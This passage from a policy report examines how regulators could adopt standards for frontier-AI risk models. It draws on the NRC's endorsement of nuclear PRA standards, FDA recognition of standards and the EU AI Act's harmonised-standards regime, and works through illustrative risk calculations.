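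Courts have since made access easier by limiting what publishers can block. The standards body ASTM International sued the nonprofit Public.Resource.Org for posting standards that governments had incorporated into law. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit sided with the nonprofit, holding that non-commercial publication of incorporated standards is fair use (copying the law allows without the owner's permission), according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc*.

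A later case involved UpCodes, a for-profit company that posts building codes online, along with ten ASTM standards that the codes incorporate. ASTM asked for an order to stop UpCodes from posting the standards while the lawsuit continued. On 7 April 2026, the Third Circuit appeals court upheld a lower court's refusal to grant the order, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) records. Because the case was at an early stage, the court decided only that UpCodes was likely to succeed with its fair use defence.

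The court's reasoning would apply fairly well to a standard for AI risk models. According to LawNext's *Third Circuit Rules That UpCodes Publication of Incorporated Building Standards Is Likely Fair Use* (2026), the judges stressed that technical standards are factual works and that UpCodes had the distinct purpose of telling people what the law is. They did not hold the company's copying of the full standards against it. ASTM had updated nine of the ten standards by then, but UpCodes was still displaying the versions cited in the building code. If the binding edition of an AI standard became outdated, readers would likewise need the old text to know their legal duties.

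Copyright owners dislike the ruling. The Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications* argues that the court was too ready to accept a worthy purpose as a reason for copying, contrary to a recent Supreme Court decision. The proposed Pro Codes Act would have let publishers keep their copyright in incorporated standards if they let everyone read them online for free. It narrowly missed the two-thirds majority it needed in a House vote in July 2024. Europe has also had litigation over access to harmonised standards.

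An AI regulator does not need to wait for the courts to settle this. Before incorporating a standard, it could ask the publisher to post a free read-only copy, as many standards bodies already do, and could compensate the publisher for lost sales if necessary. The publisher would lose few sales because very few companies train frontier models.

### One level for every developer

How well incorporation works with graded requirements depends on how the agency drafts the rule. Imagine that a committee publishes an AI risk-model standard in 2028 with a lower and a higher level. The simplest rule would be:

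> Every frontier developer must maintain, for each of its frontier models, a risk model that meets the higher level of the 2028 edition.

A single requirement for all deployments is easy to understand and leaves little room for evasion, since a developer gains nothing by describing a major release as a minor one. But a week-long trial by 20 employees would need a risk model of the same quality as a release to hundreds of millions of people. Developers would complain about the cost, with some justification, and the agency might respond by choosing the lower level for everyone.

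That would be worse, because a developer could then rely on best guesses even for its most capable model.

### A level for each decision

A better rule would name the decisions and give each one a level. In outline, it might have five parts:

1. Before making a decision in the table below, a frontier developer must have a risk model that meets the 2028 edition at the level shown.
2. If more than one row applies, the developer must meet the strictest.
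3. The developer must send the agency the unredacted risk model, and the findings of reviewers who did not build it, at least 30 days before any decision that needs the higher level.
4. The agency may require the higher level for any other decision by a written order that gives its reasons.
5. A developer may use a different method if the agency has approved it in advance.

| Decision | Level required |
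|---|---|
| Short internal trial without access to outside systems | Lower |
| Update that adds no significant capability and weakens no safeguard | Lower |
| Wide internal use | Higher |
| First public release of a more capable model | Higher |
| Weakening a safeguard on a released model | Higher for every step that the safeguard affects, and for the final calculation |

The last row relies on a risk model being able to meet different levels on different requirements. In the blackout example, a developer might want to relax a safeguard that stops its model from helping people attack control systems. This could raise both the 10% chance that a group obtains useful help and the 5% chance that it then breaks in. The developer would need higher-level estimates for those two steps, and a calculation that allowed for any judgement the two estimates shared. It could keep its rougher estimate of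 how often a break-in causes an expensive outage, because the safeguard doesn't affect that.

The rule's weak point is the boundary between the rows. A developer in a hurry would have an incentive to call a new model an update, so "more capable" would need a definition that the agency could check, such as a margin on specified tests. Tests written into a regulation would become outdated. The agency could put them in a separate guide and incorporate that guide by reference, as the NRC does with code cases. Uncontroversial changes might then take four months instead of three years. Alternatively, the agency could keep the standard out of the rule and require review against a version that it had endorsed in guidance.

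Some wording that works well in a committee document would cause trouble once fines depended on it. For example, the nuclear standard's Category II calls for realistic estimates of the "significant" sequences. A reviewer and an analyst can agree on a sensible meaning, but a developer facing a penalty will argue that the word is too vague to enforce. The agency could add a condition that any sequence contributing at least 1% of the total risk counts as significant. If the total were 0.001 outages a year, every sequence with a frequency of at least 0.00001 a year would need a realistic estimate.

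Even a well-drafted rule of this kind would not limit the risk itself, because a developer could meet the higher level, report an alarming result and still go ahead with the release.

### When a developer has a better method

A binding standard can also get in the way of a developer that knows more than the committee did. The 2028 edition might require developers to estimate the chance that criminals get past a model's safeguards by combining the judgements of several experts. In the blackout example, the experts' answer was 10%. Now a developer hires skilled testers to attack the safeguards 400 times, and they succeed 12 times, or 3% of the time. With this figure, the estimated risk falls to

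2 × 0.03 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0003 outages a year,

less than a third of the original figure.

The developer might be right that an experiment is better evidence than opinion. But it also has an interest in the lower number, and paid testers may give up sooner than a criminal group would. Under a binding rule, the developer would need permission to replace the required method with its own.

The NRC's regulation offers a model for handling requests to depart from a standard. Under 50.55a(z), an operator can use an alternative to the incorporated codes if the agency authorises it first. The operator must show either that the alternative provides an acceptable level of quality and safety, or that compliance would cause hardship without a compensating gain in quality and safety. In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting operators request alternatives to more of the regulation's requirements, partly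 to reduce the need for formal exemptions, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*.

An AI developer would usually rely on the first ground. The developer would have to explain how it chose the testers, how long they worked, what they knew about the safeguards, and why their success rate is a fair guide to how often real attackers would succeed. The agency could approve the method for one release, reject it, or accept it on the condition that the developer also report the experts' figure. Many developers with a new model due in a few weeks would probably do both calculations from the start to avoid the dispute.

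If the method proved reliable, making every developer apply separately to use it would be wasteful. The committee could publish it as an alternative to the expert-judgement requirement, and the agency could add it to an incorporated list, as the NRC does with code cases. Any developer could then use it without applying. Circular A-119 similarly recommends that agencies consider accepting other suitable standards as alternative ways to comply. But agency staff would still have to understand the method well enough to approve it, and until they did, developers would have to keep using expert judgement.

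## Endorsing the standard with exceptions, as the US nuclear regulator does

A regulator that endorses a standard in guidance leaves more room for better methods, because the standard is only one way to meet a general duty. The developer that measured a 3% success rate would not need an exemption to use that result, but it would still have to convince the regulator that its testers were a fair substitute for real attackers. The NRC has handled PRA this way since 2004.

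### One acceptable approach

The NRC endorses the standard in Regulatory Guide 1.200. Revision 3, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), describes "one approach acceptable" to the agency's staff for judging whether a PRA is good enough to support a regulatory decision. The guide covers light-water reactors, the type that nearly all US plants use.

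Regulatory guides are not regulations, and the NRC says that "compliance with them is not required". A plant operator can use a different method if it gives NRC staff a sufficient basis for the findings they must make to approve a request. The guide often uses words such as "requirement", but only because the staff kept the language of the standard they were endorsing.

In July 2000, two years before the standard's first edition, the staff set out the scope and minimum features of an acceptable PRA. The current guide's much longer account covers the hazards a PRA should include, the analyses it needs, how detailed they should be, and how closely the model should match the plant as built and operated. The staff compared the standard's requirements with this account when deciding what to endorse. A regulator without its own view of a good risk model would have little to test a standard against,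 and would probably have to accept or reject it whole.

### Correcting the standard line by line

The guide's first appendix goes through the 2009 edition of the standard in ten tables, one for each part. The NRC uses three marks:

- No objection, when the staff accept the text as written.
- No objection with clarification, when the text is unclear or ambiguous and the staff explain how they understand it.
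- No objection subject to a qualification, when the staff have a technical concern and supply a change that resolves it.

The staff have no objection to most requirements. For the others, they reprint the relevant words with additions in bold and deletions struck out, so an analyst can see exactly what to do differently. Five entries show the range of these changes.

| Subject and number | Mark | The NRC's change | The NRC's reason |
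|---|---|---|---|
| Using outside experts (1-4.3.3) | Clarification | "Should" becomes "shall" | "Should" does not set a minimum |
| Purpose of peer review (1-6.1) | Clarification | Reviewers must assess the assumptions, and examine enough of the PRA to agree on every applicable supporting requirement | Reviewers might think they could skip some requirements |
| Combining generic and plant data (DA-D1) | Clarification | Analysts can no longer replace Bayesian updating with an "equivalent statistical process" | No other approved process is available |
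| Records of repairs (DA-C15) | Qualification | Analysts must use the plant's own records, and add industry records when those are insufficient | Analysts might discount the plant's record in favour of the industry's |
| Probability of repair (DA-D9) | Qualification | A new requirement to estimate the chance that a repair comes too late, for each accident sequence | The standard covered collecting the data but not calculating with it |

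The two entries on repairs remove an easy way to make a plant look safer than it is. If a pump fails during an accident, the crew might fix it before the core overheats, and an analyst who counts on such repairs calculates a lower risk. The original text let analysts collect repair records from the plant "or" from the industry, so an operator with slow repair crews could have read it as permission to use industry records of faster repairs instead of its own.

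Some of the changes are larger than their marks suggest. The staff call it a clarification when they remove the alternative to Bayesian updating, an option that the committee had offered. Another "clarification" raises a threshold from 90% to 95%. An operator can treat a departure from the standard as insignificant if the sequences that make up at least that share of the risk are unaffected. A departure that affected sequences carrying 7% of the risk would therefore pass at 90% and fail at 95%. Anyone who relies on an endorsement like this has to read every entry, including the clarifications.

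With one exception, the staff also took no position on the documents the standard cites, so the agency avoids endorsing a long chain of references that nobody there has checked.

### From the operator's model to the NRC's decision

Suppose an operator wants permission to keep one of its two emergency diesel generators out of service for up to 14 days, long enough for a major overhaul. The main danger is that the plant loses outside power during the overhaul. With invented figures, this happens 0.02 times a year. The other generator then has a 5% chance of failing, a steam-driven pump that needs no electricity has a 5% chance of failing, and the crew has a 40% chance of not repairing the generator in time. The frequency of core damage from this sequence is

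0.02 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.00002 a year.

Over 14 days, that comes to a probability of about 0.77 in a million. Almost all of it is extra risk, because both generators would normally have to fail. Suppose NRC staff would regard anything below one in a million as small.

The operator first identifies which parts of its PRA produce this figure, and which capability category those parts must meet for each relevant requirement. The NRC has separate guides for different kinds of decision, including one for how long equipment may be out of service. Guide 1.200 covers only whether the model behind the figure is good enough.

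Category II is usually enough, but not always. The NRC gives the example of pipe failures, which analysts do not normally include in a PRA. An operator that wants to inspect its pipes less often has to include them, because the request directly concerns them. A regulator that uses a graded standard therefore needs to be able to ask for more than the standard's usual level.

The PRA then goes to peer reviewers, who should each have experience doing the kind of analysis they review and should not review work that they or their immediate supervisor performed or supervised. They compare the PRA with the standard as the NRC has amended it, check it against the plant's design and procedures, walk through the plant to confirm what the analysts assumed, and judge whether the assumptions are reasonable. The PRA fails a requirement if the analysts ignored it throughout. A few isolated slips do not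 make it fail, but the operator has to correct them or show that they are irrelevant to the request.

The reviewers record their concerns as "facts and observations", and call the more serious ones findings. Here they notice that the 40% came from an industry-wide list of repairs. The operator never checked its own records, or asked how many of those repairs would have been finished before the core overheated. The reviewers write a finding against DA-C15 and DA-D9.

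The operator can correct the estimate and ask independent assessors to close the finding, but the standard does not require this before the operator uses the PRA. The operator can instead leave the finding open and justify doing so, usually with a sensitivity study that recalculates the result with a different assumption. If the chance of a late repair were 80% instead of 40%, the probability of core damage during the overhaul would double to about 1.5 in a million, which is no longer small. The operator would then have to produce a better estimate or offer another safeguard, such as a temporary generator. If the finding had concerned a flood model irrelevant to the request, the operator could easily have left it open.

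The operator then applies to the NRC. It does not normally have to send the whole model, but it must keep the full documentation for audits. The application explains:

- any changes to the plant that the model does not yet include
- any requirement that the PRA does not meet, and why this is acceptable
- the key assumptions, and what the peer reviewers thought of them
- how the operator dealt with the relevant findings
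- any parts of the PRA that are below the level the decision needs.

If the PRA meets the endorsed standard, the staff can assume that the analysis is technically correct and concentrate on the key assumptions and the reviewers' concerns. They should not need to examine the base model in detail except in an audit, though they may look more deeply at unusual requests or novel methods. The calculated risk is only one part of the decision, which also depends on traditional engineering analysis and unquantified considerations.

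Before an operator uses a new method in an application, reviewers examine the method itself in an additional, more detailed review, and the operator closes every finding. The NRC receives a summary report. If a finding remains open, the operator can ask the NRC to judge the method directly. This would suit the AI developer with skilled testers, because other developers could rely on the same review and would only need reviewers to check how they had applied the method.

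### Eleven years on the same edition

The NRC wanted to use PRA long before it had a standard for PRA. In 1995 its commissioners called for more use of PRA in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data would support it. The agency issued Guide 1.200 for trial use in February 2004. That July, the staff set out a phased plan that let operators keep using their existing methods while the agency finished its guidance. The NRC issued Revision 1 in January 2007 and Revision 2, *An Approach for Determining the Technical Adequacy of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results*, in March 2009.

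A guide should be easier to keep current than a regulation. The NRC published *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1362* (2020), a draft of Revision 3, for comment in June 2020 and issued the final version that December. But a quick process only helps if the agency starts it, and its record of doing so is uneven.

| Document | Published | Endorsed by the NRC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main PRA standard, 2009 edition | February 2009 | March 2009 | 1 month |
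| Alternative requirements for earthquakes | November 2017 | December 2020 | About 3 years |
| Industry procedure for peer review | August 2019 | December 2020 | 16 months |
| PRA standard for advanced reactors | February 2021 | March 2022, for trial use | 13 months |
| Main PRA standard, 2022 edition | 2022 | Still planned in March 2025 | More than 2 years |

The one-month gap was possible because the staff had issued their draft guide in June 2008, eight months before the edition appeared. When they updated the guide in 2020, they kept the 2009 edition, even though ASME/ANS had published another in 2013. The NRC's boiler-code rules have kept up better, despite their delays.

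The NRC staff have started on a fourth revision. In February 2022 they released a preliminary draft, *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1395* (2022), with a warning that it did not represent official positions. It reflected a proposal to extend the PRA duties that come with newer licences to plants licensed under the older process. The NRC web page on PRA quality still refers to Revision 3.

Putting an AI standard in guidance does not guarantee that it will stay up to date. The law could give the agency a deadline, such as six months, to endorse each new edition in full or in part, or explain why it won't. The staff could also write their exceptions while the committee is still working, as in 2008.

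### Endorsement on trial

An agency can endorse a standard without being certain about it. In February 2021, ASME and ANS issued a separate PRA standard for advanced reactors cooled by gas, molten salt or liquid metal. The NRC endorsed it in Trial Regulatory Guide 1.247 on 21 March 2022, according to the agency's *Endorsement of ASME/ANS RA-S-1.4 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Standard*.

Applicants can use a trial guide, but its staff positions are not final and may change as the staff gain experience. The NRC answered public comments on Guide 1.247 without changing it, and the trial ended in May 2024. In August 2026 the agency issued a first revision with minimal changes, asked for comments by 19 October, and announced that a new three-year trial would follow. The staff thought they could best resolve the remaining technical issues by testing the guide on real applications, according to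 the NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026). They plan to publish another draft after the trial, so the final guide is unlikely before late 2029, more than seven years after the first version.

That is a long time for an applicant to depend on guidance that could change. But otherwise applicants would have had no endorsed standard while the agency waited for experience that only they could provide. A regulator would be in the same position with the first AI risk-model standard. A trial endorsement would let developers and reviewers find out which requirements work, if the regulator collected the results and set a date for deciding what to keep.

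### A binding rule that refers to endorsed standards

Guide 1.200 is voluntary, but some of the NRC's regulations give the guide's endorsements legal consequences. For example, 10 CFR 50.69 lets an operator, with the NRC's prior approval, sort its equipment by importance to safety and relax special requirements for the less important items. The operator's PRA must be good and detailed enough for the sorting, and must at least cover accidents that start inside the plant at full power. The operator must also put the PRA through a peer review against a standard or set of acceptance criteria that the NRC has endorsed, and include the results in its application.

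The regulation therefore makes peer review compulsory without naming a standard, an edition or a capability category. The agency can change what reviewers look for by revising its guide, and it decides in each case whether the PRA is good enough. An operator that skips the peer review breaks the rule, but one whose PRA falls short of a requirement in the standard can still argue that the shortfall does not matter.

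Under 10 CFR 50.71(h), endorsed standards determine what a PRA must cover. The rule applies to holders of a combined licence, which authorises building and operating a plant. As the NRC summarises it, the licence holder must have a PRA that covers the kinds of initiating event and the operating modes for which endorsed standards existed a year before the scheduled date for loading fuel. It must then upgrade the PRA every four years to cover whatever the endorsed standards covered a year before each upgrade.

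Suppose a plant plans to load fuel in June 2030. The standards the NRC has endorsed by June 2029 determine what the plant's first PRA must cover. If in 2031 the NRC endorses a standard for accidents during shutdown, the operator must include those accidents in the upgrade due in 2034. The NRC can expand the requirement without a new rule, and the operator has years to prepare.

This solves much of the problem of adopting later editions automatically, because a committee's work does not affect anyone's legal duties until public officials endorse it. However, 50.71(h) sets only the scope of the PRA. For quality, the NRC still relies on the guide and its own judgement.

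The NRC used a similar approach in Part 53, a new set of licensing rules intended mainly for advanced reactors. It affirmed the final rule on 25 March 2026, and companies can choose it instead of the older licensing processes, as K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains. The text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, requires operators to maintain their risk analyses at least every five years and to upgrade them in line with generally accepted methods, standards and practices that the NRC has endorsed "or otherwise found acceptable".

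Part 53 also lets companies use other systematic risk evaluations instead of a PRA, or combine the two. The staff will need to judge these as well, and in August 2026 they asked for comments on draft instructions for doing so, the NRC's *Evaluations of Risk Assessments for Risk-Informed Decision-Making for Regulatory Applications* (2026). This flexibility makes the regulator's job harder, because a standard written for PRA may not help much in reviewing other kinds of evaluation.

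A rule for AI could borrow from both 50.69 and 50.71(h). It could require an independent review of the risk model against an endorsed standard before every major release, and let the agency decide which level each kind of release needs. The review requirement would be as binding as any other regulation, while the technical details could change with the guidance.

### Recognition at the Food and Drug Administration

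The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does something similar for medical devices. Under section 514(c) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, it can recognise all or part of a consensus standard. A manufacturer can then declare that its device conforms to the recognised parts instead of submitting all the data otherwise required. The FDA can ask for the data supporting the declaration, but it can reject the declaration only if those data do not show conformity or the standard does not apply to the device. Falsifying a declaration is illegal.

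When the FDA recognises only part of a standard, it leaves out the sections it does not accept. The NRC also rewrites requirements and adds new ones, as it did with DA-D9. A regulator that took the FDA's approach to an AI standard could decline to recognise a clause that allowed best guesses for major releases. But if the standard had no clause on shared judgements, the regulator would have to supply one in a separate document.

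Anyone can ask the FDA to recognise a standard, and the law gives the agency 60 days to accept all, part or none of it, with written reasons. A similar deadline for the NRC might have spared its applicants from using a 2009 edition for so long. But 60 days would be very little time to review a complicated risk-model standard, and an agency short of experts might respond by refusing anything difficult.

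### Industry as author and reviewer

The nuclear industry contributes to almost every part of this system, including the committee that writes the standard. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), a trade association, wrote the peer-review procedure, which the NRC endorsed in full. A group of reactor owners wrote the requirements for reviewing new methods. In June 2026 the NRC (2026) also endorsed, with clarifications, an NEI method outside PRA that some plants can use to evaluate changes to their facilities.

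Peer reviewers also tend to come from the industry, because few people outside it have built a PRA. The independence rules focus on who did or supervised the work under review. They do not expressly prevent an employee from reviewing their own company's PRA, if neither they nor their supervisor had a part in the portion under review. Reviewers from other companies may be reluctant to write harsh findings about people who could later review their work.

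The endorsement tables protect fairly well against industry influence over the standard's text. The NRC overruled the committee on repairs, outside experts and the scope of peer review, and anyone can read its reasons. The tables cannot do much about lenient reviewers, but reviewers have to document what they examined and why the PRA meets each requirement, and NRC staff can audit the results.

AI would need stronger safeguards for reviewers' independence, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and the people who understand their models often move between them. The regulator could choose the reviewers itself and charge the developer for their time. It could also require each team to include at least one reviewer from outside the industry, even if that person had less experience building risk models.

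### How closely the regulator looks

A more serious objection is that the NRC may approve a request without checking most of the model behind it. If the peer reviewers miss an error in the base PRA, the staff could easily miss it too, because they look mainly at the problems the reviewers found. The error could then affect every later decision that uses the model.

The agency argues, in part, that its staff's time is better used examining the assumptions that could change a decision. In the generator example, examining the chance of a late repair is more useful than checking the analysts' multiplication. This argument is convincing as long as the peer review is good. It is also easier to accept in nuclear regulation than it would be in AI, because a reactor still has to satisfy many engineering rules if its PRA is wrong, whereas a developer's risk model might be the main evidence that a release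 is safe.

Current reforms could increase the NRC's dependence on models that it does not review. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to revise its regulations wholesale (Executive Order 14300). One resulting proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (July 2026), would change 10 CFR 50.59, which lets operators alter their plants without prior approval if the alterations meet certain conditions. An operator could use quantitative risk results to show that an alteration causes no "more than minimal increase" in the likelihood of an accident or equipment malfunction. An operator with an acceptable programme for validating its models and measuring their uncertainty could also change some of its analytical methods without NRC review.

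The proposal's list of major provisions does not include changes to 50.69 or 50.71(h), so the rules that refer to endorsed standards appear unaffected for now. The NRC estimated in its presentation on the proposal that it would publish the final rule in December 2026.

If the change to 50.59 goes ahead, good PRA standards will matter more, because an operator could rely on its own risk figure without the NRC seeing it first. An AI regulator should be wary of allowing this at the start. It could reduce its reviews once it had compared enough peer reviews with its own detailed checks to know how often the reviewers missed something important. Until then, it would be sensible to examine a few complete risk models each year, chosen at random, as well as those that reviewers had criticised.

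### When voluntary guidance is hard to refuse

Operators, on the other hand, could complain that the guidance is voluntary only in name. An operator that departs from the standard has to show that its approach is equivalent, or that the difference does not change the significant accident sequences or contributors. That takes time and may fail, so most will find it easier to follow the guide. When the NRC approves a continuing use of PRA, it also generally requires the operator to follow a process for keeping the model up to date.

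The NRC offers some protection against this. Its staff do not intend to use the guide for "backfitting", or imposing new requirements on plants that are already approved, without meeting the conditions in a separate regulation. An operator that thinks the staff have used the guide this way can appeal. The agency also asked for public comments on the latest revision, although the law does not generally require this for guidance.

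It would be good for an AI regulator if most developers followed the guidance, but a court might decide that the guidance was really a rule that the agency had issued without the proper procedure. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit set aside guidance on monitoring air pollution because the Environmental Protection Agency was treating it as binding. A developer that wanted to avoid a demanding risk-model standard could make the same argument.

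The agency can reduce this risk by putting the firm duties, such as having an independent review before a major release, in a regulation issued after notice and comment. It should also take comments on its endorsements and give reasons for its exceptions. But it has to be willing to accept other methods in practice. If it turned down every developer that used a different method, whatever the evidence, it would struggle to persuade a judge that the standard was only one acceptable approach.

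## Granting a presumption of conformity, as the European Union does

The European Union avoids much of the argument over whether guidance is a rule, because its legislation states in advance what legal effect a standard has. Article 40 of the AI Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and to general-purpose AI models. If a system or model conforms to a harmonised standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

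A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised standards body writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Legislators specify the result they want, and engineers work out how to achieve it. This approach comes from product safety. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains that its use in the AI Act sets the Act apart from earlier EU laws on digital technology, such as the General Data Protection Regulation.

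### From request to citation

The procedure starts with a standardisation request, in which the Commission specifies the legal requirements the standard must cover and a delivery date. CEN and CENELEC's *From policy to practice* (2026), a set of training slides, describes the request as a precondition for citation. A standard from a US engineering society, however good, would therefore give no presumption of conformity in Europe unless a European body adopted it in response to a request.

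European bodies often adopt international standards, but only where they fit the law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards gives the example of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The standard's goals and definitions did not match the AI Act's rules on quality management, so the Commission asked for a new one.

That request went to CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies for general and electrical engineering. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, brings together experts from the national standards bodies. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022) explains that CEN and CENELEC do not pay these experts, and that confidentiality rules stop them from revealing working drafts. Once the experts agree on a complete draft, the national bodies vote and comment on it in a stage called the enquiry. The experts then revise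 the text, and the national bodies hold a formal vote.

According to Pouget and colleagues, a working group may drop material that proves too controversial and leave part of the request unanswered. In a standard for AI risk models, a clause requiring developers to carry uncertainty through the whole calculation would be an obvious candidate for removal.

Commission officials attend the committee's meetings but do not draft the standard. After CEN and CENELEC publish it, the Commission assesses whether it satisfies the request and the Act. If it does, the Commission adopts a short decision that lists the standard by number, date and title. The European Commission's (2026) July decision on digital product passports took effect on the day the Official Journal published it, and the presumption began the same day. This last step can be much quicker than a US rulemaking, but the earlier steps are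 not.

### Who has to prove what

The European Commission says the presumption "shifts the regulatory burden of proof on public authorities". Suppose a cited standard tells developers to combine several experts' judgements to estimate how often attackers get past an AI model's safeguards. A developer does this and arrives at the 10% used in the blackout example, but the Commission, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, has seen tests in which attackers succeeded 30% of the time.

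The NRC could just ask for a better estimate, whereas the Commission would have to show that the developer misapplied the standard or that the law requires more than the standard does. Authorities can rebut the presumption, so the tests might be enough, but the Commission would have to produce and defend them.

The presumption also applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations" (Article 40). Article 55 of the Act requires providers (the companies that put models on the market) to "assess and mitigate" the systemic risks of the most capable general-purpose models. A standard for risk models might cover only the assessment. A provider that followed it could rely on the presumption for its estimate of 0.001 outages a year, but would still have to prove that its safeguards were adequate. Each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to the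 legal requirements, to show how far the presumption extends.

A provider can also comply without following the standard. For general-purpose models, Article 55 then requires the provider to demonstrate that its alternative is adequate, and the Commission assesses the evidence. The developer that measured a 3% success rate could defend that figure this way, much as it could under NRC-style guidance.

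Several EU product laws also let manufacturers assess their own products, without an outside assessor, if they have applied harmonised standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, keeps this option for products that contain high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards, or an official substitute, covering all the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems.

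It would be a mistake to copy this for AI risk models by letting developers that declare conformity skip outside review. A manufacturer can test whether a hook holds a given weight, but deciding whether an analyst's assumptions are reasonable takes judgement, which is why the nuclear industry uses peer reviewers.

The presumption of conformity does not establish that an AI model is safe. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider for further safeguards if a Commission evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. Where necessary, it can also ask the provider to restrict or withdraw the AI model. A provider could receive these requests even if its risk model fully complies with the standard.

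### Controls that mostly subtract

Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standardisation, gives the Commission several ways to limit a standard's legal effect. Article 41 of the AI Act adds another.

| Control | Who can start it | Effect | Closest equivalent at the NRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing citation | Commission | No presumption | Declining to endorse an edition |
| Citing with a restriction | Commission | No presumption for particular clauses or uses | A qualification, but without replacement wording |
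| Formal objection | A member state or the European Parliament | Commission must decide whether to cite, restrict or withdraw | None, though anyone can comment on a draft guide |
| Withdrawal | Commission | Presumption ends, often after a transition | Revising the guide |
| Common specifications | Commission, under certain conditions | Presumption for those who follow the Commission's own text | Requirements that NRC staff add |

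The closest the Commission can come to endorsing a standard with exceptions is to cite it with restrictions. In January 2025 it cited EN 18031, a group of cybersecurity standards for internet-connected radio equipment, with several restrictions. The standards could be read as accepting a device whose user chose not to set a password, so the Commission withheld the presumption of conformity from any device that allowed this. Manufacturers could still sell such devices but had to use an outside assessor.

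The NRC can do more, because its staff can write a missing requirement themselves, as they did for late repairs. A restriction only removes the presumption. If an AI standard had no clause on judgements that affect several steps, developers would have to work out the right calculation themselves or wait for the committee to add a clause.

Governments can file a formal objection to a standard that the Commission has accepted or is about to accept. If France thought the standard let developers ignore too many unlikely events, it could send the Commission a detailed explanation, and the Commission would have to consult experts and decide on the objection. Independent researchers cannot use this procedure, so they would need to persuade a government or the Parliament to object for them.

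The European Commission often withdraws references to standards gradually. In a decision on consumer products, it confirmed some references to older standards and set dates for withdrawing others. This delay gives manufacturers time to redesign products such as pushchairs. It would be less suitable for an AI standard that turned out to omit an important route to catastrophe, because developers would keep their presumption of conformity until the reference was withdrawn.

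Common specifications come closest to the NRC's power to write its own requirements. They are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself, and following them also gives a presumption of conformity. A provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. The Commission can adopt common specifications only if it has already requested a standard and the request has failed. The request may have failed because no body accepted it, or because the standard was late, did not comply with the request, or did not adequately address fundamental rights. The Commission also cannot adopt them if it expects to cite a suitable standard.

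As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standard for general-purpose models, including frontier models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The Commission therefore cannot yet write common specifications for their risk models under Article 41, even if it thinks the need is urgent, because it must first request a standard and that request must fail.

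### Five years to the first citation

The standards for high-risk AI systems show how long the procedure can take.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | JTC 21 meets for the first time |
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards by 30 April 2025 |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates the request, with a new deadline of 31 August 2025 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures and aim for the end of 2026 |
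| May 2026 | The draft risk management standard is ready for enquiry |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones its rules for high-risk systems |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites the first standard |

CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines. This had no automatic consequence, because a request stays in effect after its delivery date. The work was difficult partly because the committee was writing standards for a law that legislators were still changing. The Commission had made its 2023 request while the AI Act was still a proposal, according to its 2025 request.

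The request was also large, covering ten areas that included risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. European standards bodies have struggled with smaller requests. Pouget and colleagues mention earlier delays to standards for medical devices and radio equipment.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also decided that if the enquiry on a standard went well, they would skip the formal vote and the committee would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version.

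This saves time but somewhat weakens consensus. If a national body pointed out a real mistake during the enquiry, the standard could still pass, and the mistake would remain until a new version corrected it. Meanwhile, the Commission might cite the uncorrected text. CEN and CENELEC reply that the working groups still see each draft and that the enquiry stays open to all national members and stakeholders. That answer is fair for minor comments but weaker for a provision that sets how much evidence a developer needs before a major release.

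By late October 2026, only one of a much larger set of AI Act standards had been cited in the Official Journal: EN 18286:2026, on quality management. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The citation came almost three and a half years after the original request, somewhat longer than the NRC took to adopt the 2021 edition of the boiler code.

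A quality management standard covers how a company organises its work, including its procedures and responsibilities. It can help ensure that one person writes a risk assessment and another approves it, but it would not reveal that the estimate in the assessment came from multiplying three best guesses.

The standard closest to risk models is prEN 18228, a draft on AI risk management whose enquiry text dates from May 2026 (CEN and CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). In Germany, the public could comment on the draft from 11 September to 11 November (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). The experts still have to deal with the comments, and the Commission has to assess the result. Even without a formal vote, a citation before 2027 looks unlikely. The draft also supports the rules for high-risk systems, so a citation alone would not give frontier developers a presumption of conformity for their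 models.

The Act's main rules for high-risk systems were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them, citing the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. Regulation 2026/1744, which the EU adopted on 8 July and which took effect on 27 July, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

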